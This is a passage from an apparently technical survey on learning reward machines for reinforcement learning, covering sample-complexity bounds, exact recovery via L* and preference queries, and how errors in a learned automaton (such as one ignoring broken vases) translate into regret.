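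Let f be the target, g the automaton for the intended task and h the one that the learner returns. If h and g disagree on an episode, then either h disagrees with f or f disagrees with g. Therefore

Pr[h ≠ g] ≤ Pr[h ≠ f] + Pr[f ≠ g].

Collecting more episodes reduces only the bound on the first term. The second term is the probability that the agent delivers coffee and breaks a vase in the same episode. If the agent delivers coffee in half of its episodes, this probability is 1% when it breaks a vase in one delivery out of fifty, and 25% when it does so in every other delivery.

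Measuring the second term requires the designer's own judgement. If the designer watches 300 randomly chosen episodes and agrees with the recorded label every time, Pr[f ≠ g] is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This is the test-set bound applied to the labels instead of the automaton, and it holds only for the behaviour policy that produced those episodes.

The event alphabet can also leave out d, the symbol for vases, in which case the traces dco, cdo and cod all become co. The table shows the result for each combination of labels and events, with at most four states and ε = δ = 5%.

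| Do the labels penalise breakages? | Is there a symbol for breakages? | What the learner can find | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | an automaton for the intended task | 449 |
| no | yes | an automaton that ignores breakages | 449 |
| yes | no | often no consistent automaton, since co can have both labels | 14,042 (imperfect fit) |
| no | no | an automaton that ignores breakages | 338 |

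If the labels penalise breakages but the alphabet has no symbol for them, the problem may be visible in the data. If 1% of episodes include a breakage, a sample of 338 episodes has a 97% chance of containing at least one rejected delivery. But a learner that must fit every label may explain the rejection with a false rule. For example, if the agent happened to visit the coffee machine three times before a delivery with a breakage, the learner may return an automaton that forbids three visits. A learner that tolerates noise will probably treat the episodes with broken vases as mislabelled and return the automaton that ignores breakages.

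If both the labels and the alphabet leave out the vases, nothing in the data reveals the omission. The guarantee then requires 338 episodes instead of 449, because there are fewer automata over two events than over three. Parac and colleagues require the recorded events to contain enough information to determine the reward, and these do, because the button's reward depends only on the coffee and the office.

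## From low error to the same automaton

Suppose the labels do penalise broken vases and the alphabet has a symbol for them, so the target is the four-state automaton for the intended task. A learner can still satisfy the PAC guarantee with a different automaton, because the guarantee limits only how often the two automata disagree on episodes from D.

### Rivals that the sample doesn't expose

Take a careful agent that delivers coffee and breaks a vase in only one episode out of 5,000. For four states, three events, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the theorem requires 2,241 episodes. The probability that none of them is a delivery with a breakage is

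(1 − 1/5,000)^2,241 ≈ 0.64.

In that case the three-state rival, which ignores breakages, fits the whole sample. A learner that looks for the smallest consistent automaton will return one with at most three states, so it can't return the target. The guarantee still holds, since the rival's error is 0.02%, a fiftieth of the limit.

Low error implies recovery only if every automaton in H that differs from the target has an error above ε. Let γ be the smallest error of any automaton in H that accepts different traces from the target. Putting γ in place of ε in the theorem gives a sample size for recovery:

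m ≥ (1/γ) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The three-state rival shows that γ is at most 1/5,000, so the formula gives at least 112,020 episodes. H also contains closer rivals. One differs from the four-state automaton in a single entry, so that reading d in the "vase broken" state leads back to the start, as if a second broken vase cancelled the first. This automaton wrongly accepts ddco, but it is right about every episode with fewer than two breakages. If it is wrong about one episode in a million, the formula gives 22.4 million episodes. If the agent never breaks two vases in one episode, γ is 0 and no number of episodes is enough. A designer can't work out which case applies, because calculating γ requires both the target and D.

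One rejected delivery in the sample wouldn't be enough either, because the learner could still explain it with a false rule, such as one about how the episode began. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) studies how many states a DFA needs to accept one given string and reject another. For two different random strings of the same length, it needs at most four states on average, because the strings usually differ in one of their first few symbols.

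### Strings that tell two automata apart

If two DFAs accept different sets of traces, they disagree on some fairly short trace. For automata with n₁ and n₂ states, the argument about shortest paths used for JIRP limits its length to n₁n₂ − 1. As Demaine and colleagues point out, the usual algorithm for minimising automata gives a better limit,

n₁ + n₂ − 2,

and no lower limit holds for all automata.

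Bordais and Neider prove the key step, that two automata accepting different traces disagree on some trace of length at most n − 2, where n = n₁ + n₂ is their total number of states. They group together states, from either automaton, that no continuation of length up to i can tell apart. For i = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. If no group splits when i increases by one, none ever will. There can't be more than n groups, so all the splitting is over by i = n − 2. If the automata accept different traces, their start states are in different groups by then.

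For the four-state coffee automaton and the three-state rival, the limit is five, and the shortest disagreements, such as dco, have length three. But even a short string can be very improbable. If each event is an independent, uniformly random choice among k symbols, an episode begins with a particular string of length L with probability k^(−L). To see that string at least once with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to collect

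m ≥ k^L · ln(1/δ)

episodes. If the learner gets a label after every step, it will notice the disagreement even when the episode continues.

With L = n₁ + n₂ − 2, distinguishing two particular four-state automata over three events takes at most 2,184 episodes. For two ten-state automata over five events, the bound is about 11 trillion. Ruling out every incorrect automaton in the class at once adds ln|H| to ln(1/δ), which raises these bounds to 16,333 and about 480 trillion.

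Those are worst-case figures, but a simple task can also be very hard to recover. Suppose the agent succeeds only if its first eight events occur in one particular order, with five possible events at each step. The target has ten states, nine for progress and one for a mistake. A one-state automaton that rejects everything is wrong about only one random episode in 5^8, or 390,625. After 12,506 episodes, enough for an error of at most 1%, there is a 97% chance that the agent has never succeeded, in which case the one-state automaton fits every episode. The agent needs about 1.17 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success.

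Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives a similar example, in which each hypothesis accepts exactly one binary string of length n. If a PAC learner has seen no accepted string, it can guess any string it hasn't seen. Its guess is almost certainly wrong when n is large, but its error is very probably low, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n. A learner that has to find the exact string by proposing hypotheses one at a time may need 2^n − 1 attempts.

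### Characteristic samples and identification in the limit

In 1967, long before PAC learning, Gold proposed a definition of learning that requires recovery. The learner receives labelled traces one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every possible trace, and gives a hypothesis after each. It achieves *identification in the limit* if, from some point on, its hypothesis is correct and never changes. The learner doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

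| | PAC learning | Identification in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | independent episodes from D | any sequence that eventually includes every trace |
| Result | error at most ε on D, with probability at least 1 − δ | exactly the target |
| Number of examples | known in advance | finite but unknown |

A learner that always returns the smallest consistent automaton, with a fixed rule for ties, identifies every DFA in the limit. If the target needs n states, every other candidate with at most n states disagrees with it on some trace of length up to 2n − 2, and the sequence of examples eventually includes all of those traces.

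A *characteristic sample* for a given target and learner is a finite set of labelled traces such that the learner returns the target from any correctly labelled sample containing the whole set. If every target has one, the learner identifies all of them in the limit. In PAC learning, however, the traces are drawn from D, which may give some of the traces in this set a tiny probability or none.

The characteristic sample also depends on the learner. The ten traces that were enough for RPNI on the coffee task contain no d, so the three-state rival fits them all, and a learner that looks for the smallest automaton would learn the wrong automaton. All 1,093 traces up to length six form a characteristic sample for that learner, but 31 well-chosen traces are enough, and an algorithm that chooses its own traces can find them.

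### Learning by asking

Angluin published such an algorithm, L*, in 1987. It uses equivalence queries, which return a counterexample when the proposed automaton is wrong, and *membership queries*, which return whether the target accepts a particular trace. In reinforcement learning, a designer could answer a membership query, or a program could steer a simulator through the trace and record the reward.

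L* keeps the answers in an *observation table*, with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry is the label of the string formed by the row's prefix followed by the column's suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, explains that inference algorithms typically rely on the correspondence between an automaton's states and classes of prefixes that get the same label whichever suffix follows.

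L* can build an automaton from the table once two conditions hold. The table must be *closed*, meaning that extending a prefix by one symbol never produces a row that isn't already a state. It must also be *consistent*, meaning that prefixes with the same row still have the same row after any further symbol. On the coffee task, L* could proceed as follows:

1. The teacher rejects the empty trace, c, o and d, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample co.
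2. L* adds c and co as rows. The empty trace and c have the same label, but reading o next gives different results, so L* adds o as a column. To fill in the table it asks about cdo and cod, among others, and the teacher rejects both. L* now proposes three states, with every broken vase sending the agent back to the start. The teacher returns dco, which this automaton wrongly accepts.
3. L* adds d, dc and dco as rows. So far d has had the same row as the empty trace, but c followed by o separates them, so L* adds co as a column. It then proposes the four-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

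These four rows of the final table show why the automaton needs four states:

| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by o | followed by co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | reject | accept | no coffee yet |
| c | reject | accept | accept | carrying coffee |
| co | accept | accept | accept | delivered |
| d | reject | reject | reject | vase broken |

The full table contains the labels of 45 traces. Appending the three suffixes to the four prefixes above and to their one-symbol extensions produces 31 of these traces. Any automaton with at most four states that labels those 31 traces correctly is identical to the target except for the names of its states, so the 31 labelled traces form the characteristic sample mentioned earlier.

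Every counterexample leads L* to at least one new state, so it needs at most n equivalence queries for an n-state target. Its running time is polynomial in n, the number of events and the length of the longest counterexample. This doesn't contradict the cryptographic hardness result, because in that setting a membership query would amount to having the owner of the private key decrypt a message of the learner's choice. Equivalence queries alone aren't enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

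A teacher who can confirm that an automaton is correct on every trace may be hard to find, so L* can use Angluin's tests on random episodes, with more episodes in each successive test. This turns exact identification into PAC learning, so rare disagreements can again go unnoticed. With ε = δ = 5%, the three-state automaton from step 2 has to pass a test of 88 episodes. It is wrong only if the agent completes a delivery after the last breakage, which happens in at most one in 5,000 of the careful agent's episodes. The automaton therefore passes with a probability of at least 98%, and L* stops with it if it does.

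Even so, this automaton is closer to the target than the one that ignores vases, because it correctly rejects cdo and cod. L* learned that breakages matter by making queries about them, although they almost never occur in the agent's own episodes.

### REMAP: learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on each. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to this kind of feedback. In its algorithm, REMAP, the teacher says which of two traces they prefer, or that the two are equally good. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2025) combines such comparisons with ordinary membership labels.

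REMAP fills its observation table with unknowns instead of labels. When the teacher rates two traces as equally good, REMAP merges their unknowns, so there are never more distinct unknowns than possible values. REMAP can then check whether the table is closed and consistent, and so work out the states and transitions, without knowing any of the values. A constraint solver then chooses values that agree with all the teacher's comparisons.

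The solver can choose the wrong values. If the possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and the teacher has so far distinguished only two levels, the solver might choose −1 and 0 when the right values are 0 and 1. REMAP therefore needs the correct value with each counterexample, as well as comparisons. Every failed equivalence query reveals either a missing state or a wrong or unknown value. With v possible values and n states, REMAP makes at most v + n − 1 equivalence queries, or five for the coffee automaton.

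Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks in OfficeWorld and ten in CraftWorld, a grid world in which the agent collects materials and makes things. They ran it 100 times on each task. The teacher was a program with access to the true reward machine, so its preferences never contradicted each other. In six of the CraftWorld tasks, the published machine allowed two different transitions when two events happened at once, so the researchers added a state to make it deterministic.

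With exact equivalence queries, REMAP recovered the correct machine every time. With sampled queries, the share of runs that recovered it rose towards 100% on all 14 tasks as the teacher tested more sequences per query. The teacher drew these sequences at random, with an average length of five events. Only about 1.4% had 20 events or more, so a mistake that affects only long sequences would take many samples to find.

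Recovery here meant giving the right output on every sequence in a large test set, which had about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks and up to 24.6 million for the others. The test set included both random sequences and sequences that followed the true machine's specified transitions from the start state. Including the second kind makes the test much stricter than using random sequences alone, but passing it still doesn't prove that the machines are equivalent.

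Hsiung and colleagues also measured *regret*, the difference in average reward per step between policies trained on the true machine and policies trained on the learned one. They trained 100 policies on each true machine and ten on each of the 100 learned machines. Average regret fell to zero on every task as the number of samples per query increased. This comparison reveals harmful mistakes only if the true machine scores both sets of policies, since a learned machine that ignores vases would give full reward to an agent that breaks them.

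With exact equivalence queries, REMAP needs somewhat more comparisons than L* needs labels. The number of comparisons was close to 0.21 · N ln N, where N is the number of distinct sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 labels. REMAP usually needed many more comparisons when the equivalence queries were sampled.

### What an optimal policy reveals

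Sometimes there are no rewards or preferences to learn from, only the behaviour of an agent that already does the task well. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask how much of the reward machine such behaviour determines. They give their learner the environment's dynamics, the event that belongs to each position, and the probability of each of the agent's actions at every position after every history of events up to some length, called the *depth*. They don't give it the rewards or the machine's state.

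Suppose an agent stands between the coffee machine and the office. If it heads for the office after the history c but for the coffee machine after an empty history, the two histories must lead to different automaton states. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest automaton that separates every pair. It then looks for rewards that make the observed policy optimal. The agent is assumed to maximise its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes the optimal policy unique.

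Shehab and colleagues call machines *policy-equivalent* if their optimal policies in a given environment choose actions with the same probabilities after every history. They prove that their algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one if the depth is at least

(number of positions) × (maximum number of machine states)².

For the office's 108 cells and four machine states, the formula gives a depth of 1,728. A much smaller depth can be enough. In one experiment, an agent patrolled four rooms on a 16-cell grid in a fixed order. The formula gives a depth of 256 for this task, but a depth of six left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed.

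In another experiment, similar to the coffee-and-vase task, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, while the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random and its behaviour no longer shows whether it succeeded or failed. The true machine has four states, but more than 1,000 four-state machines fit the policy, and so does one with only three states.

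A three-state machine can merge success and failure without changing the robot's best behaviour. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth the same as a single reward of 10. A machine that gives 10 for success, 0.2 for the forbidden arrangement and nothing afterwards therefore creates the same incentives as the true one. Its rewards differ from the true machine's, so a learner that had seen the rewards could have ruled it out.

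In their 2026 work, Shehab and colleagues also remove the event labels, so the learner must work out which positions matter as well as how the machine uses them. The sufficient depth stays the same. In a 16-cell warehouse, a robot repeatedly carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. From the policy at depth nine, the method gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells their own labels, and recovered the machine up to renaming. The learner could therefore still recover the machine without a symbol for vases, as long as the agent avoids them and the learner can see where it goes.

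The data become very large because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with depth. At depth nine, the patrol task without labels had about 414 million pairs of trajectories to separate, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. An active version searches for pairs that split the remaining candidate machines evenly, so that one answer can eliminate half of them. It started from the full policy at depth six and queried at most 250 pairs at each further depth. By depth 13, it had eliminated every candidate except the true machine, up to renaming, in 29 of 30 trials, and its pairs took up only 0.15 gigabytes. Random queries still left 378 candidates on average.

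These guarantees assume that the learner knows the agent's exact action probabilities. A designer would have to estimate them from recorded runs, and estimation errors can make two histories that lead to the same state look different. Policy equivalence also applies to a single environment. If the agent can't reach any vase in the building where the designer observes it, machines with and without a rule about vases are policy-equivalent there, but may lead to different behaviour in another.

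## From low error to good behaviour under the learned reward

An approximation of the target automaton may be good enough for a designer if an agent trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on the target. Low error on the sampled episodes doesn't guarantee this, because training produces a new policy with its own distribution of episodes, and the Occam theorem gives no bound for that distribution.

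### Where the lost reward comes from

Suppose an episode's true reward is 1 if the target f accepts the trace and 0 otherwise, and the designer trains an agent on a learned automaton h instead. Let J_f(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J_h(π) its average reward according to h. The policy π* is the best one under f, and π̂ is the trained policy, which we assume is the best one under h. The *regret*, J_f(π*) − J_f(π̂), is the true reward lost by training on h. It splits into three parts:

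[J_f(π*) − J_h(π*)] + [J_h(π*) − J_h(π̂)] + [J_h(π̂) − J_f(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy does better than π̂ under h. In the outer brackets, the rewards differ only on episodes where f and h disagree, and by at most 1. Therefore

regret ≤ (error of h under π*) + (error of h under π̂).

The same argument works for any episode reward between 0 and 1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use a similar decomposition for reward models learned from human preferences.

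With accept-or-reject labels, only wrong rejections matter under π*, and only wrong acceptances matter under π̂. The three-state automaton that ignores broken vases never rejects a valid delivery, so all its regret comes from breakages that the trained agent causes. A one-state automaton that rejects everything makes only wrong rejections. In the earlier task with eight events in a fixed order, it was wrong about only one random episode in 390,625. But the best policy performs the sequence every time, so the error under π* is 100%. An agent trained on this automaton gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so the reward doesn't favour learning the sequence.

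If training finds a policy that is worse than the best one under h, the shortfall adds to the regret. This can happen even when h predicts every reward. In another task with a key and a locked room from Wu and colleagues, the agent earns its reward by reaching a toilet in that room and then sitting on a sofa elsewhere. A two-state reward machine that records whether the agent has reached the toilet predicts all the rewards, but an agent in the corridor can't tell from the machine's state whether it already has the key.

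### How much the error can grow

Let C be the largest ratio, over all episodes, between an episode's probability under the new policy and its probability under the behaviour policy. An automaton's error is the total probability of the episodes it gets wrong, so an error of ε under the behaviour policy becomes at most Cε under the new policy. If C bounds the ratio for both π* and π̂, the regret is at most 2Cε. If either policy can produce an episode that the behaviour policy never produces, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

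In the building described earlier, where the shortest route goes through a vase, an agent trained on the rival breaks a vase on every delivery. If the sample came from the careful agent, which breaks one in 5,000 episodes, the probability of a disagreement rises from 0.02% to 100%, and the trained agent earns no true reward.

C can be much larger. Suppose the agent has four actions, takes ten steps, and chose every action uniformly at random while the designer collected the sample. If the environment is deterministic, each of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 action sequences had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. A trained policy can follow one of them every time, so C reaches 4^10. To be sure that h is right about every sequence, the designer needs an error below 4^(−10). For four-state automata over three events and δ = 5%, the theorem requires

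4^10 × (28 × 0.693 + 3.0) ≈ 23.5 million episodes.

At this point the automaton's small size no longer helps. By the union bound, about 17.7 million random episodes are enough to see every action sequence with 95% confidence, and a table of the results would then be enough. A designer who controls the simulator could instead try each sequence once, which takes 1.05 million episodes.

### Covering states instead of whole episodes

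Two routes to the same cell count as different episodes, although their difference may have no effect on the reward. Jia and colleagues therefore compare coverage measured by ratios for whole episodes, as above, with coverage measured by ratios for each combination of state and action at each step. The second ratio is never larger than the first and can be exponentially smaller. For example, on an open floor there are 252 ten-step routes to a cell five steps to the right and five steps down. A random walk follows any particular route with probability 1 in 1,048,576, but is in that cell after ten steps with probability 1 in 4,161.

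For rewards that depend only on the current state and action, Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This holds even if the data contain only the total reward of each episode.

For a reward machine, the state has to include the history that the machine remembers, so we use triples of the agent's cell, the true machine's state and the learned machine's state. Under the behaviour policy, the two machines give different rewards at any given step with probability at most ε. Let C′ be the largest ratio, over all steps, triples and actions, of the probability of that triple and action under the new policy to their probability under the behaviour policy. Under the new policy, the machines then disagree at any given step with probability at most C′ε, so the error over T steps is at most T · C′ · ε.

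C′ is often far smaller than C, but not always. Suppose the agent has to enter a 20-digit binary code and gets a reward only if every digit is right. If it presses buttons at random, it gets each digit right half the time, so the state "everything correct so far" becomes half as likely with every digit, and C′ is about a million.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound for tasks of this kind, in which the data record only whether all the steps succeeded. For 20 steps, no learner can guarantee expected regret below 1/8 with fewer than 262,144 episodes, even though the ratio for visible states and actions is at most 2.

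Theoretical results differ on whether covering individual steps is enough when feedback compares episodes. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds showing that it isn't in general, even if the reward depends only on the state and action. Jia and colleagues prove upper bounds that use only this coverage, as do Ren and Xie. These results seem to conflict unless their assumptions differ importantly. For automata, the 20-digit code already shows that covering the visible states isn't enough.

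### When a data distribution is safe

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the gap between error and regret for arbitrary reward functions. They measure a learned reward's average error on a distribution over states and actions, as a fraction of the true reward's range. They scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has 1. A distribution is *safe* for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every reward function within the error limit leads to regret below L, whichever of its optimal policies the agent learns.

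If every state-action pair has positive probability, the distribution is safe for small enough ε. But for any fixed ε, the distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and visits only pairs whose total probability is below ε. The learned reward could then equal the true reward except on those pairs, where it takes the maximum value. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under it.

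In a large environment, this can make every distribution unsafe. For example, if 200 bad policies share no combinations of state and action, at least one of them visits combinations with a total probability of at most 0.5%, so no distribution is safe for an error limit of 1%.

The positive result also applies to reward machines if the state includes the states of both machines, because a guarantee for all reward functions covers those that an automaton can express. The negative result applies only in part, because the misleading reward in the proof may need a large automaton, which a limit of four states could exclude. But a size limit doesn't necessarily exclude the most harmful misleading rewards. In the coffee task, the harmful rival is smaller than the target, so any limit that allows the target also allows the rival.

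### Collecting new episodes and relearning

One remedy is to run the trained policy, compare the rewards with the automaton's predictions, and relearn if they differ. In the building where the shortest route goes through a vase, the rival fails this test on the first delivery. Angluin's schedule of increasingly long tests works here too, as long as the policy stays fixed during each test. With overall confidence 1 − δ, an automaton that passes has an error of at most ε under π̂, so the agent earns nearly as much reward as the automaton predicts.

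This doesn't rule out that the agent could earn more. In the code task, the automaton that rejects everything has 100% error under π*, yet it passes every such test because an agent with no reason to try the right code will almost never enter it.

Choosing the automaton optimistically fixes this. Among all consistent automata in H, the learner picks the one under which an optimal agent would earn the highest reward. The target is one of the candidates, so this predicted reward is at least J_f(π*). If the automaton then passes its test, the agent earns at least the predicted reward minus ε, so its regret is at most ε, a bound that doesn't contain C.

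Optimistic learning can take many rounds. Each failed test may eliminate only one automaton, so in the code task the agent could have to try up to 2^20 codes. An optimistic learner also finds out that broken vases matter by breaking them, which is harmless in a simulator but not in an office.

### Staying close to the data

A designer who can't experiment can instead limit how far the new policy moves from the behaviour policy. If no episode may become more than ten times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy, the agent will deliver coffee and break a vase in at most ten episodes out of 5,000. Regret relative to the best policy within this limit is at most 20ε. But the limit may exclude π*, in which case there is no guarantee relative to the best policy overall.

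The limit has to apply to whole episodes. If each action can become at most 1.1 times as likely, an episode of 100 steps can still become almost 14,000 times as likely.

A common alternative is to penalise the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two distributions of episodes, which is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. A divergence of 1 would still allow the careful agent's breakage rate to rise from 0.02% to about 17%. At a divergence of ln 5,000, or about 8.5, the agent could break a vase on every delivery. Fluri and colleagues also find that this kind of policy regularisation doesn't remove the gap between error and regret in general.

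*Pessimism* gives a better guarantee. The learner scores each policy by the lowest reward that any consistent automaton in H would give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Since the target is one of the consistent automata, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its score. The score of π* is at least J_f(π*) − Cε, where C now covers only π*. The regret is therefore at most Cε, and this bound does not depend on how rarely the behaviour policy produced the episodes that the agent avoids.

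In the coffee task, suppose the sample contains the successful delivery co but no breakages. The three- and four-state automata both fit the sample, but a delivery that breaks a vase earns nothing under the four-state one. The trace co earns 1 under every consistent automaton, so a pessimistic agent that can reliably produce co will do so and leave the vases alone, even though the sample doesn't show that breaking them is bad. The agent may also avoid a second visit to the coffee machine if the sample contains no example of one.

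For rewards that depend only on the state and action, Ren and Xie give a pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, that learns from one noisy total reward per episode. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, OPAC needs on the order of T⁴C/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best total reward, where C depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions of π*. They prove that the factor T⁴ is unavoidable, whereas the known lower bound with a reward at every step has only T³. For automata, computation is a further obstacle, because finding even one small consistent automaton is NP-hard and a pessimistic learner has to consider every such automaton.

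### Guarantees for regular decision processes

The results closest to a complete guarantee for unknown automata concern *regular decision processes*, in which a hidden automaton determines the probabilities of observations as well as rewards. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm, RegORL, that learns a policy from a fixed set of episodes. It uses half of the episodes to infer the automaton, merging states unless their continuations have clearly different probabilities. It then adds the automaton's states to the other half and runs an ordinary offline learning algorithm on it.

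The number of episodes needed to infer the smallest correct automaton is

21 ln(8QAO/δ) · √(T ln(2ARO)) / (d · μ),

where Q, A, O and R are the numbers of states, actions, observations and possible rewards. The number d is the smallest positive probability of any combination of state, action and observation at a given step. The *distinguishability* μ measures how well the behaviour policy reveals the difference between states. For any two states at the same step, some continuation must differ in probability by at least μ.

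With 44 states, four actions, three observations, two rewards, ten steps, d = 0.1%, μ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 15 million episodes. Learning the policy takes on the order of T³QC/ε² more episodes, where C is the largest ratio for the automaton's states and actions under the optimal policy. A variant of the algorithm ignores rarely visited states, which removes d from the bound and requires only that C be finite. Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the order of T/μ + CT²/ε², using a broader measure of distinguishability. The dependence on distinguishability and on C therefore doesn't come only from their choice of algorithm.

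Distinguishability can be very low even when the data contain plenty of evidence. Suppose an agent with an unbroken record then delivers coffee half the time, by any of 1,000 equally likely routes. After a breakage, the same routes bring no reward. No single continuation differs in probability by more than 0.05 percentage points, although the total probability of a reward differs by 50 percentage points. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the probabilities of sets of continuations, such as all those containing a reward. The number of episodes still grows in proportion to 1/(dμ), but μ can be much larger. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some tasks the reduction is exponential in the length of the episode.

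In Deb and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the smallest automaton didn't always lead to the best policy. On the Mini-hall navigation task, the state-merging tool FlexFringe returned an automaton with 897 states, and the resulting policy earned an average reward of 0.33. The new method returned one with 5,134 states, and its policy averaged 0.91. Deb and colleagues think FlexFringe's policies were probably worse because its heuristics aren't designed to preserve reward.

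These guarantees all assume that μ is positive, which a designer can't confirm by checking that the agent visited every state. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows this with a maze in which the agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. In one model, running reveals the cue again, and in the other it produces a random result. An agent that always waits visits both states that record the cue, but its data fit the two models equally well, so collecting more episodes never changes a Bayesian learner's odds between them.

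Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that decides whether a behaviour policy can distinguish two models. If the set of actions the policy may take doesn't depend on the history, the algorithm searches the pairs of states that the two models can reach together. It looks for a pair where an action the policy sometimes takes has different outcome probabilities in the two models. If there is no such pair, more data from that policy won't distinguish the models. The search took 4.65 seconds for about a million pairs. The distinguishability assumption failed in three of four test environments, and in each case adding the experiment that the algorithm identified restored it.

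A designer could use this method to compare the learned automaton with a specific alternative. It would certify that no amount of data from a policy that never touches a vase can distinguish the rival from the four-state automaton. If the search may also use actions that break vases, it would find that breaking a vase and then delivering coffee distinguishes them. But the designer has to think of the alternative first. Checking a whole class of automata that nobody has listed is an open problem.

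### Learning a policy when the reward machine is known

Several papers prove PAC guarantees for reward machines and avoid these difficulties because the agent receives the machine or can observe its state. The ε in these guarantees limits how far the policy falls short of the best one under the given machine, not how often the machine is wrong. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves such a result for any known reward machine with discounted rewards. The proof works because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after 66 steps adds less than 0.01, so the agent can treat the task as a short one.

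*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduces QR-Max, an algorithm that needs less data because it learns the environment and the reward machine separately. The result of stepping left from a given cell doesn't depend on whether the agent has coffee, so QR-Max learns it once and reuses it in every machine state. In an office with 108 cells, four actions and four machine states, it has to estimate the outcomes of 432 cell-action pairs instead of 1,728 combinations of cell, action and machine state. It can learn each of the machine's transitions from a single observation. QR-Max doesn't need to know the machine's transition table in advance, but it must observe the machine's current state. The paper leaves inferring that state to future work.

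In this literature, "regret" usually means the total reward lost *while learning*. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, bound it with a main term that doesn't grow with the number of machine states. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, prove upper and lower bounds for tasks that continue indefinitely. Lin and Zhang also show how an agent can explore without rewards and later find a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward, given a good enough planning algorithm. The agent learns from this exploration how the environment responds to its actions, but the designer has to supply the reward afterwards.

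If the supplied machine is inferred, the policy guarantee limits only the shortfall under h, and the errors under π* and π̂ still add to the regret. The convergence proof of Corazza and colleagues, the policy-equivalence result of Shehab and colleagues and REMAP's experiments, which measure regret, all concern inferred machines, but none bounds the regret after a given number of episodes. Regret is measured relative to the target, so if the labels don't record broken vases, an agent with zero regret may still break them.
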